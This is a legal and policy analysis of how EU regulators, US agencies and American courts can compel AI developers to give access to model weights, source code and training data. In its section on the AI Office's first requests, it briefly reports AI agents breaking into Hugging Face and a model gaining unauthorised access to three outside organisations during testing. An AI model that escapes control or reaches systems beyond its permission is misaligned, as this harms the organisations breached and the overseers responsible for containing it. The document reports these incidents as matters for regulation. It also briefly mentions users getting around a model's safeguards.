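The European Commission published a draft of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 in March 2026, and the final version came into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under Article 2, a decision may require access through programming interfaces, "internal access", and access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure hosting the model. It may also let evaluators "inspect and modify the system state" while they interact with the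 model, which probably covers most of the white-box tools researchers use.

The Commission may ask for "all levels of access granted to employees" and for more than that, so a developer can't refuse on the ground that it reserves some operation for its most trusted engineers. Evaluators with employee-level access could copy the weights only if the developer's security lets at least one employee do so. Even if it doesn't, the Commission could ask for the weights separately.

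The decision can set minimum response times and volumes. Without such a rule, a developer could technically comply by offering a connection too slow for the thousands of queries that a serious test may need. Developers also can't impose constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", which probably means they can't leave the public filters on during a test of the underlying model.

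Training data isn't on the list, and Article 92 is about access to a model. The Commission could argue that the list only gives examples, or that employees' access includes the data, but an information request under Article 91 looks like the safer way to get the data. The access power is therefore much more useful for investigating a dangerous ability than for finding out whether a developer trained on pirated books.

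It is also unclear whether "access to model weights" means giving the Commission a copy. The provisions on response times and hosting infrastructure make most sense if the model stays on the developer's computers. Otherwise, the Commission would have to find hardware that could run the model. But Article 2 doesn't exclude a copy, and a decision could specify delivery of the file as the "technical means" of access.

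A developer's best defence against a demand for a copy of its model would be Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The implementing regulation requires only that access be "appropriate" to the evaluation's objectives, but an implementing regulation can't loosen the Act it implements. A copy is hard to describe as strictly necessary if tests on the developer's servers would answer the question.

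A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) objected that this test sets too high a bar for regulators and that the Act doesn't define it. The objection is fair for documents, since an official often can't prove that a document is necessary before reading it. It is less persuasive for weights, because few investigations need a copy of them and a leak could do great harm. A separate question is whether the regulation may lawfully add weights to Article 92, which mentions only source code.

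### Switching off the developer's logs

The Commission may require a developer to disable any logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the logs would show the developer the test questions, any classified material in them and what the Commission suspects.

But developers also need logs to spot strange logins and large data transfers that could signal an attempt to steal their weights. If someone hijacked an evaluator's account while logging was off, the developer might not notice. The Commission might also miss it, because the regulation doesn't require it to keep its own record.

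The words "to the extent necessary" allow a compromise. The developer could stop recording the evaluators' questions but still record how much data left its systems, or a third party could hold sealed logs. The regulation requires neither arrangement, so a developer would be wise to propose one before the Commission adopts its decision.

### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, and it will probably need them because its own staff is small. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people. Pour Demain, a policy group cited by Christoph, recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose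 models by 2030.

The Commission can recruit experts through a public call or under the EU's procurement rules. It can also directly appoint members of its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Most members work in academia, and each has signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the Commission's page on the panel.

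Article 3 of the regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This protects the evaluation from conflicts of interest, but it may exclude some of the most experienced testers, because the organisations that know how to examine frontier models have often learned by working with developers.

Experts must commit to keeping sensitive information confidential and to maintaining "appropriate security protocols" throughout their appointment. The Commission must assess beforehand whether they have such protocols or access to them, but the regulation doesn't set a security standard or require anyone to inspect an expert's computers. The same general duties apply whether an expert reads a test report or holds a set of weights.

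A developer can object to an expert only on the criteria in the Act, which are expertise, independence, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The criteria don't include security, although a developer could argue that a careless expert isn't diligent. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to maintain adequate confidentiality measures, which is a useful deterrent but doesn't help if someone has already stolen the file.

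### The case file and the delivery of evidence

Evidence can reach more people if the Commission decides to pursue a fine. Once the Commission has sent a developer its preliminary findings, the developer gets the documents mentioned in them under Article 8, with other companies' secrets redacted. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see every document on the file without redactions.

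These outsiders can't be the developer's employees. If they take a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or the three years after it, they must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents.

This creates a risk for other companies, but no new risk for the accused developer's own weights, which the developer already has. If the Commission obtained a rival's source code to compare two developers' safeguards, the accused developer's technical experts could ask to examine it. The Commission can let them read it only at its premises, or in exceptional circumstances withhold it if the likely harm outweighs the code's importance to the defence. If a rival's weights were ever on the file, they would be an obvious candidate for withholding.

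Article 9 prohibits the Commission from disclosing business secrets that it obtains for formal proceedings, apart from the access described above. But the Commission can demand access to a model before it opens proceedings, and material obtained then seems to have only the more general protection of Article 78 and the EU's rules on professional secrecy. If a company misses a deadline to identify or justify its trade secrets, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

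Article 14 requires companies to send documents "or any other information" by digital means, with a qualified electronic signature on the documents. The signature proves who sent a file and that nobody has altered it since, but doesn't prevent anyone from reading the file. The article doesn't mention encryption, although the Commission may issue technical specifications that could require it. Companies can use registered mail or hand delivery only if digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult.

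The rules in Article 14 suit a developer's written defence, which can't exceed 50 pages. They are much less suitable for weights, because an encrypted drive carried by a courier may be safer than a transfer over the internet. Article 14 probably doesn't govern access to weights, since Article 2 lets each decision set the technical means. But under Article 7, a developer that submits source code as part of its defence must send it through the Article 14 channel.

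### Unanswered questions about a copy

If a decision required a copy of the weights, the Commission would take custody of them with few written rules on how to protect them.

| Question | Existing rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Where may the Commission or its experts keep the weights? | None specific to weights | A list of approved places or systems |
| How must they protect the weights? | "Adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" | A named standard and an independent check |
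| When must they delete the weights? | As soon as they no longer need them | A date and proof of deletion |
| What happens when an expert leaves? | The same duty to delete applies | A procedure for returning or checking files |
| Who tells the developer about a theft? | None in the regulation | A duty to report and a deadline |

The duty to delete the weights might not apply for a long time. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and each investigative step, including a request for access, restarts that period. The total can reach ten years, not counting any time the Commission's decision is before the Court of Justice. The Commission can also reopen a closed case. A cautious official could therefore find reasons to keep the weights for more than a decade. It would be better to delete the copy after testing and keep its hash, while the developer preserves the original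 file.

The Commission could answer all these questions in its decision requesting access. But Article 2 only requires it to set conditions for how the developer gives access, not for its own conduct. The CFTC left a similar gap in its 2016 proposal on trading code.

### The talks over access in spring 2026

In spring 2026, before the Commission's powers took effect, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The offer raised a question about the Commission's own security. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer but said that who would get access had not yet been decided, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. He named the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's digital policy department as possibilities.

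Anthropic was slower to agree to give access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had set off a debate about AI and cybersecurity. It had limited the model to selected technology and security companies. After four or five meetings, Regnier said it was too early to speculate about access, and he avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for it. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model directly.

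Pisonero Hernández reported that by June Anthropic had offered ENISA access. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said access to models would become mandatory from August "where necessary".

Politico asked Regnier what safeguards the Commission was preparing, since access to such a model could itself become a security risk. He replied that the Commission would take precautions where needed, but gave no specifics. This was a weak answer even if OpenAI was offering only the use of its model and not the weights, as seems likely. An intruder who took over an official's account could use a strong hacking model without stealing it. The regulation adopted that July didn't specify the safeguards either.

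### The first requests and the escaped agents

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer at a firm that represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

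EU competition law exempts companies from fines for ignoring a "simple request", but the AI Act has no such exemption. The Commission may have adopted the gentler practice anyway. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that companies that don't respond would first get a new request, and only then risk a fine.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI from stealing their models, including how they used cybersecurity and physically protected their infrastructure. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. Some developers didn't receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30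 companies how they complied with copyright rules. It had contacted developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered its informal questions.

A developer can answer all of this without giving anyone access to its weights. But the answers on theft also need careful protection, because a detailed account of how several leading developers guard their models, stored in one place, would help a thief choose a target and a method.

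The AI Office also sought information about two incidents from that summer. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and to know whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. On 9 October, its scientific panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped control.

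Virkkunen said the same day that Europe's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). Legal experts had already questioned how far the powers extended (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). In October, lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption put testing beyond those powers.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If a model escaped before release, its developer can argue that the Act didn't yet apply to it. If that argument succeeded, the European Commission couldn't demand access to the model under Article 92. That would be a serious gap, because developers usually discover a model's most dangerous abilities before release.

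The Commission has some good replies. The exclusion covers only the period before release, so it gives little help to a developer that was testing a model already on sale. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, which supports a wider reading, although guidelines don't bind the courts. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. No court has yet ruled on the question.

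Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had apparently not adopted an Article 92 decision against either company, and it had announced none against any other developer. The Commission can demand access to a model without first opening proceedings, and opening them wouldn't automatically give it access.

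For these two incidents, the most useful evidence is probably the logs of what the agents did, the test setup and the exact model versions. When the Commission investigated X under the Digital Services Act, it ordered the company to preserve documents about its algorithms. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models give it no express power to issue such an order. The Commission could request the logs, but it might have to rely on the developers to keep the old weights.

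## United States emergency powers and proposed laws on access to models

The United States has no federal law like Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which expressly allows a regulator to examine a general-purpose model. The federal government has instead relied on older laws about defence production and exports, and on developers' cooperation, to learn about frontier models or to use one on its own terms. These laws give it a lot of leverage, but none clearly entitles it to a copy of a model's weights.

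### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defense. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" several times, and presidents now use it in many kinds of emergency. Two parts of the Act matter most for AI.

Section 705, codified in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect a company's "premises or property" and take sworn testimony. The president may use these powers only to enforce or administer the Act, which includes studying whether American industry could support national defence. Officials must first define the scope of their inquiry and make sure no federal agency already has adequate data. Anyone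 who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

The section doesn't mention software, but "property" is broad, and officials could argue that it lets them inspect weights on a developer's servers. They would have a harder time demanding a copy. Congress wrote the section with paper in mind, and a company can keep its records where they are if it first supplies a certified copy or formally agrees with the government on what they contain. The first option wouldn't protect the weights, because a certified copy is as dangerous as the original. The second is more promising, because the developer could offer an agreed statement of the model's hash and test results and keep the file.

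Officials must keep information confidential if the company asks them to, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. But the section, like the rules that bound the CFTC, sets no standard for protecting files from hackers.

Title I of the Defense Production Act covers production. The U.S. Code section *Priority in contracts and orders* allows the president to make companies accept defence contracts they are capable of performing and put them ahead of other work. It also allows him to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary. The government regularly uses the priority power to buy things, including software. It used the allocation power to ration metals such as aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since,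 so nobody knows how far that power extends.

The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The government therefore can't simply seize model weights under the Act. It would have to present the demand as a contract, an allocation or a request for information.

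### The 2023 order asked about weights, not for them

President Biden used the Act in his October 2023 executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from the research institute LawAI, the order's reporting rules applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Until officials set a different threshold, the rules covered most such models if their training had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

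These companies had to report how they trained their models, how they kept the training secure, and how the models performed when testers tried to make them misbehave. They also had to report who owned and possessed the weights and how the weights were protected. The order did not require anyone to hand over the weights, so the government could learn where they were and whether they were properly protected without creating another copy.

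Even this was an unusual use of section 705. The Commerce Department had mostly used it for one-off surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. The 2023 order instead required reports "on an ongoing basis". Opponents objected that the Act was about production rather than restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI considered both arguments legally dubious, but thought such an aggressive use in peacetime raised real questions about executive overreach.

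Commerce began requiring reports by late January 2024. Later that year it proposed a rule that would have set regular reporting requirements for developers and for companies with large computing clusters (GovInfo). Technology groups threatened to challenge the order, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, the political news site NOTUS reported. A second order that week told officials to review everything agencies had done under the first (Federal Register (2025)). Section 705 did not change, so a later president could demand the same information.

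### An Act that is about to expire

Congress must renew the Act regularly and sometimes misses the deadline, as it did when the Act lapsed in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that in December 2025 Congress extended the Act to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, extended it again to 11 December 2026. The president signed the bill in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. No further renewal had been reported by 5 December.

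If the Act lapses, Title I's powers to prioritise and allocate end with it. The effect on section 705 is less certain. That section lets the president gather information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* lists the sections that survive, and section 705 isn't one of them. The government could argue that the two-year period would be meaningless if section 705 ended with the rest of the Act. A company could reply that Congress would have listed the section if it had wanted it to survive. A developer that received a demand during a lapse would have a respectable argument for refusing, but it wouldn't be safe to assume the power had ended.

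Congress is considering a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the law to September 2031 and might narrow Title I. Under the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president could use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. In *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Davidson (2026), one of the bill's supporters, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill.

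The new condition may not restrain a determined president much, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves. But the government would have to formally declare one before compelling a developer to supply its model, which current law does not require.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless the company agreed to the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

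Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explained the next day in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the legality of such an order depends on what exactly it requires. Rozenshtein assumed that Hegseth was threatening to use Title I, a far more coercive power than the one behind Biden's reporting rules. The government's position would be strong if it only wanted priority access to the service that Anthropic already sold, but the dispute was not about priority.

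The more likely demand was for the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was an existing product on different terms, since the weights and abilities would be identical. It could also cite the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions were part of the service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

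The distinction matters because it is unclear whether the Act can force a company to supply something it doesn't normally make. Some federal agencies believe it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have needed to state this power clearly, and didn't. The Commerce Department's rules also let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied", or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought that neither side had an easy case, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

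The government would have a weaker case if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology, but the Supreme Court has been sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws.

The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a New York judge refused the FBI's request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law than the Pentagon would, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position. The Constitution also limits such demands in several ways. For example, forced retraining might violate Anthropic's freedom of speech.

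Neither order would require Anthropic to give the Pentagon a copy of the weights, because Anthropic could remove the contractual restrictions, or even retrain the model, while still running it on systems it controlled. If the Pentagon also demanded the weights, the question about new products would arise again and be harder for the government to answer. A developer that sells only the use of its model could say that the file is "an item not supplied". The government would have to show that a copy was another way of delivering the same service, which is difficult when the copy would let it alter the model and run it without the developer.

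A company that received a Title I order would probably comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block it, because refusal can be a crime. This is reasonable when the dispute is over a contract term, which a court can restore, but it works badly for model weights. A developer that hands over its weights and later wins in court cannot be sure that every copy is gone. It should therefore ask the court for relief before it delivers anything, or offer to run the model for the government in the meantime.

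The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead of carrying out the threat, and the company challenged the designation in court. Rozenshtein had already pointed out the contradiction in calling a company's technology both a risk to the military and so essential that the government must compel access to it. The case was still going on in late June, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

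No court has ruled on whether Title I applies to frontier models. In September 2026 Trump said that the Act and other existing laws already gave him the power to rein in AI threats, but experts warned that nobody had tested these laws on frontier models (Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Even so, Baker has observed that the government can sometimes get a result through consultation just because it may have such a power.

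### The June 2026 order on early access

The Trump administration had shown little interest in AI safety until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find security flaws alarmed intelligence officials. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities and decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

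Under the order, developers of those models may give the federal government access to them 30 days before release (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, 2026). An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release.

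"Access" could mean anything from an account on the developer's service to a copy of the model's weights. The order's stated purpose is to measure models' hacking abilities. Officials can do this by querying a version with its filters off, without having a copy. By late June, the government had not published the procedures or standards for the reviews. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* advised developers, before taking part, to assess the scope of the access and the safeguards during the early access window. The law firm added that the government's "trusted partners" might also get early access. A developer would need to know who those partners were and what they could do.

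### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic gave the government a preview of its next public model, Fable 5, and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Within days of its release, there were reports that users could get around the safeguards and use the model to create cybersecurity threats.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5, and gave it 90 minutes to comply. The controls also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to allow access for only American citizens, so it disabled the affected models worldwide. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government.

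Export law can reach this far because it defines exports broadly: showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States can count as one. Commerce had already tried to control model weights in a January 2025 rule that created a special export category for them. In May 2025 it told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. HSF Kramer found that the June 2026 controls were the first to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

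On 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to give a limited set of vetted users access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had chosen to work with the government rather than challenge the controls in court. It also changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect information about users' citizenship. HSF Kramer describes this as cooperation to address the government's concerns, but doesn't specify any further access that Anthropic agreed to give in return or mention a demand for the weights.

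Export controls let the government stop a developer from sharing a model, but they don't entitle officials to examine it. They could also obstruct other countries' regulators. While the June controls were in force, Anthropic would have needed permission from Washington to let a European official test Fable 5. If the European Commission ordered access to a model under similar controls, the developer might have to break one government's law to obey the other's.

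### How voluntary the access is

A developer faces no formal penalty for declining the early review, but the government making the request has shut down a competitor's main product at 90 minutes' notice. HSF Kramer concluded that the threat of export controls creates "significant risk around nonparticipation". The government also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations, and it didn't need a licensing law to do so.

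The events of June show that cooperating before release doesn't protect a developer if officials later change their minds. Anthropic had taken part in the kind of early review that the order encouraged, and the government imposed the controls anyway. Because Anthropic had cooperated, its case isn't evidence that the government punishes developers who refuse. A developer might reasonably conclude that it should offer more access next time, or that offering access gains it very little.

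The access is probably best understood as negotiated under pressure. This may work well for an ordinary test of a model's hacking abilities, because both sides can move faster than a court and the developer can suggest a safe method. But a formal order has some advantages for the developer. An Article 92 demand comes with reasons and set conditions, and even section 705 requires officials to define the scope of their inquiry. A developer that volunteers access has only the protections it negotiates, and it may struggle to insist on them if its product could be taken offline the same day.

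Developers should therefore ask for the same terms in a voluntary agreement as they would want in an order. The agreement should name the model version and the tests, keep the weights on the developer's systems, and specify who may see the results. If the government refuses to put these terms in writing, the access probably isn't really voluntary.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

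One bill in Congress would compel access to AI models, expressly including their weights. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. The largest models had probably passed that threshold by the time of the bill's introduction.

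Developers would have to take part and, on request, supply the "materials and information necessary" for the programme. Under the bill, these could include a system's underlying code, its training data, its weights, and details of its training and design. A developer that failed to comply could not release its system commercially and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The richest developers could afford the minimum fine, which adds up to $365 million a year, but the ban on release would hurt them much more.

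The sponsors argue that companies have rushed unsafe products to market, and that Congress needs independent evidence about the dangers before it writes permanent rules. The programme would study risks such as loss of control, attacks on infrastructure and harm to workers and civil liberties. The Department of Energy would then have to propose a lasting system of federal oversight. There is a good case for choosing this department, because its laboratories would be well placed to run classified tests, with decades of experience handling nuclear secrets and some of the world's most powerful computers.

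Republican officials, libertarian commentators and industry groups had objected even to Biden's order, which only required reports. They have much more to object to in this bill. No covered system could go on sale unless its developer complied, so the programme would work much like a licence, and an official could delay a product by asking for more material. The bill would also require the department to consider options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation, which might well make developers hesitate to give it their weights.

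The more practical problem is security, because the bill provides for classified testing but doesn't say where the department must keep the weights, who may copy them or when it must delete them. If officials used the power fully, one department would hold the weights, code and training data of every leading American developer, and a single successful intrusion could expose them all. As in the AI Act, the word "necessary" gives developers some protection, but fines would accumulate and their products would stay off the market while they argued about it.

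Congress could fix most of this without weakening the programme. It could require the department to test models on the developer's systems by default, and to explain in writing why it needs a copy before asking for one. It could also write the storage rules into the law.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

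### The White House accord

The administration has preferred agreements with developers. On 29 September 2026 Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House said six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

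A developer that hires its own auditor can decide how much access the auditor gets. This arrangement keeps the weights out of government hands, but it leaves the auditor in the same weak position as the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, would be a natural place to set a minimum level of access for auditors too.

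## Court orders to disclose source code and training data in lawsuits

In lawsuits, American judges have made AI developers hand over copies of their training data and disclose millions of user conversations. Judges needed no new law to do this, because discovery applies to AI companies as it does to anyone else. They have been more protective of source code, and no publicly known order from 2025 or 2026 required a developer to hand over a model's weights.

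### Relevance, proportionality and the burden of proof

Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, one side in a lawsuit can demand evidence from the other only if the evidence is relevant to a claim or defence and the demand is proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court considers the importance of the issues, the money in dispute, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit.

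A party starts with a written request. If the other side refuses or answers evasively, the party can ask the judge to compel an answer. Courts describe the burden of proof at this stage differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) expects the side resisting a request to show that it is irrelevant or otherwise objectionable. In *Kadrey*, the authors' case against Meta, the judge expected the authors to show that the discovery was "a worthwhile endeavor", according to eDiscovery Today's *Request for AI Training Data* (2025). But he didn't make them prove that Meta's fine-tuning data contained their books, since they couldn't know without seeing it.

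Narrowing a discovery request can help it succeed. The authors suing Meta at first appeared to want all the data described in several sections of the company's research papers, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) called "a staggering amount". They narrowed the request at the hearing, and the court granted part of it.

Trade secrecy alone doesn't defeat a request. Under Rule 26(c), the owner of a secret can ask for a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and sets rules for handling it. The two sides usually negotiate the terms and ask the judge to approve them.

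### Why X could not see OpenAI's source code

X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in 2025 over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. They claim the deal unlawfully shut out rival chatbots, including Grok. They asked for OpenAI's source code, arguing that they needed it to show that Apple could also have integrated Grok and to rebut any defence that this was technically infeasible.

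OpenAI had already handed over technical information about the relevant programming interfaces. It also offered to agree that neither side would use proprietary source code as evidence, or to rule out any argument that its source code made integration infeasible. X and xAI rejected both offers.

In January 2026 Magistrate Judge Hal Ray refused X and xAI's request for OpenAI's source code. The case was about whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and he couldn't see how the code was relevant to that. He added that the demand would be disproportionate even if the code were relevant. Before ordering anyone to produce such sensitive material, he would require the requesting party to show that it had first tried to build its case without it. X and xAI hadn't tried, and they still had plenty of time to do so.

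The decision seems right on these facts. Whether an iPhone can work with a second chatbot depends mostly on Apple's software and the interfaces between the companies, and OpenAI's offers had removed much of the remaining need for its code. But the ruling doesn't bind other judges, and the requirement to try other evidence first was only a secondary reason for the decision, since Ray had already found the code irrelevant.

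The same judge was more willing to order disclosure of ordinary records. In May the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) ordered X and xAI to search Elon Musk's email accounts at Tesla and SpaceX for relevant documents. It also ordered Apple to search the files of Craig Federighi, its head of software engineering, and to keep supplying weekly reports on the integration until the end of July. It refused to order a search of the files of Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, because X and xAI hadn't explained what he would have that Federighi didn't.

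### Inspection on OpenAI's machines

In the copyright cases against OpenAI, the disputed material was much more clearly relevant. Authors and newspapers accuse the company of copying their work to train its models, and the training data should show whether it did.

In 2024 OpenAI and a group of authors that included Sarah Silverman agreed on how the authors' representatives could inspect OpenAI's training data. They would work in a secure room, on a computer with no connection to the internet or any other network, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The room was at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Futurism reported that OpenAI had never before let outsiders see its training data. Debevoise noted that the court in the *New York Times* case allowed the newspaper's side to examine ChatGPT's source code under similar conditions.

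Inspection leaves the inspecting side's work less protected than the developer's files. In November 2024, lawyers for the *Times* and other newspapers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the lawyers' programs and search results from one of the machines set up for them. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the folder structure and file names, which the lawyers needed to trace where the newspapers' articles had been used. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate.

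OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. It says that the *Times* asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the lawyers should not have been using for storage. According to OpenAI, no actual data was lost and the lawyers only had to run their searches again.

Either way, the developer ran the machine that stored its opponent's work. An inspection agreement could prevent a repeat by giving the reviewers their own backed-up storage and requiring their written consent before anyone changes it. Regulators who test models on a developer's servers need the same protection.

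### Orders for copies of training data

Some plaintiffs have obtained copies of training data. In January 2025, a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to produce a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, known as "English Colang", in *Tremblay*, one of the lawsuits brought by authors. OpenAI had offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, which the plaintiffs said would miss some of the copying. OpenAI had also objected that producing the whole dataset would expose the data on a less secure system.

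The judge sided with the authors but told both sides to file an updated security protocol under seal. Sealing the protocol keeps a description of the defences away from thieves, but other courts can't learn from it and outsiders can't judge whether it was any good.

Later that year, a judge ordered Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata of two collections of pirated books, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026).

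In *Andersen*, visual artists sued four companies with image generators. According to the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), Runway delivered more than 60 terabytes of data on hard drives, and Stability AI supplied about 100 terabytes, in more than 260,000 objects, through Amazon's cloud service. The artists complained that Stability AI's data came with no list of contents and nothing to link the files to particular models. Stability AI answered that it kept the data the same way itself.

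Runway and another defendant, Midjourney, delivered copies of training data but let the artists' side only inspect their source code. They may have been less worried about the data. Runway's data came from LAION-5B, a collection of image links and captions that a non-profit had already published.

In June 2025 Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros allowed Midjourney to withhold training data that did not come from LAION. She held that only the LAION data was relevant to the artists' claims and that producing the rest would be disproportionate (Bloomberg Law, *Midjourney May Withhold Some Datasets Used to Train AI*, 2025). The artists could ask again if they could explain how the content of the other datasets would help them answer Midjourney's defence.

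Disney, Universal and other film studios got much more from the same company, Midjourney. In September 2026 another California judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must copy all the image and video data used to train its video model and five versions of its image model. The copy goes into Google cloud storage that is isolated from Midjourney and controlled by the studios' outside lawyers and experts, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Midjourney must list what it has delivered, and a named person must swear that it left nothing out. The studios can question that person under oath.

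The arrangement grew out of Midjourney's choice in November 2025 to use Rule 33(d), which allows a company to answer a written question by letting its opponent search the company's records for the answer. This can save the company a lot of work, but the records may be far more sensitive than the answer.

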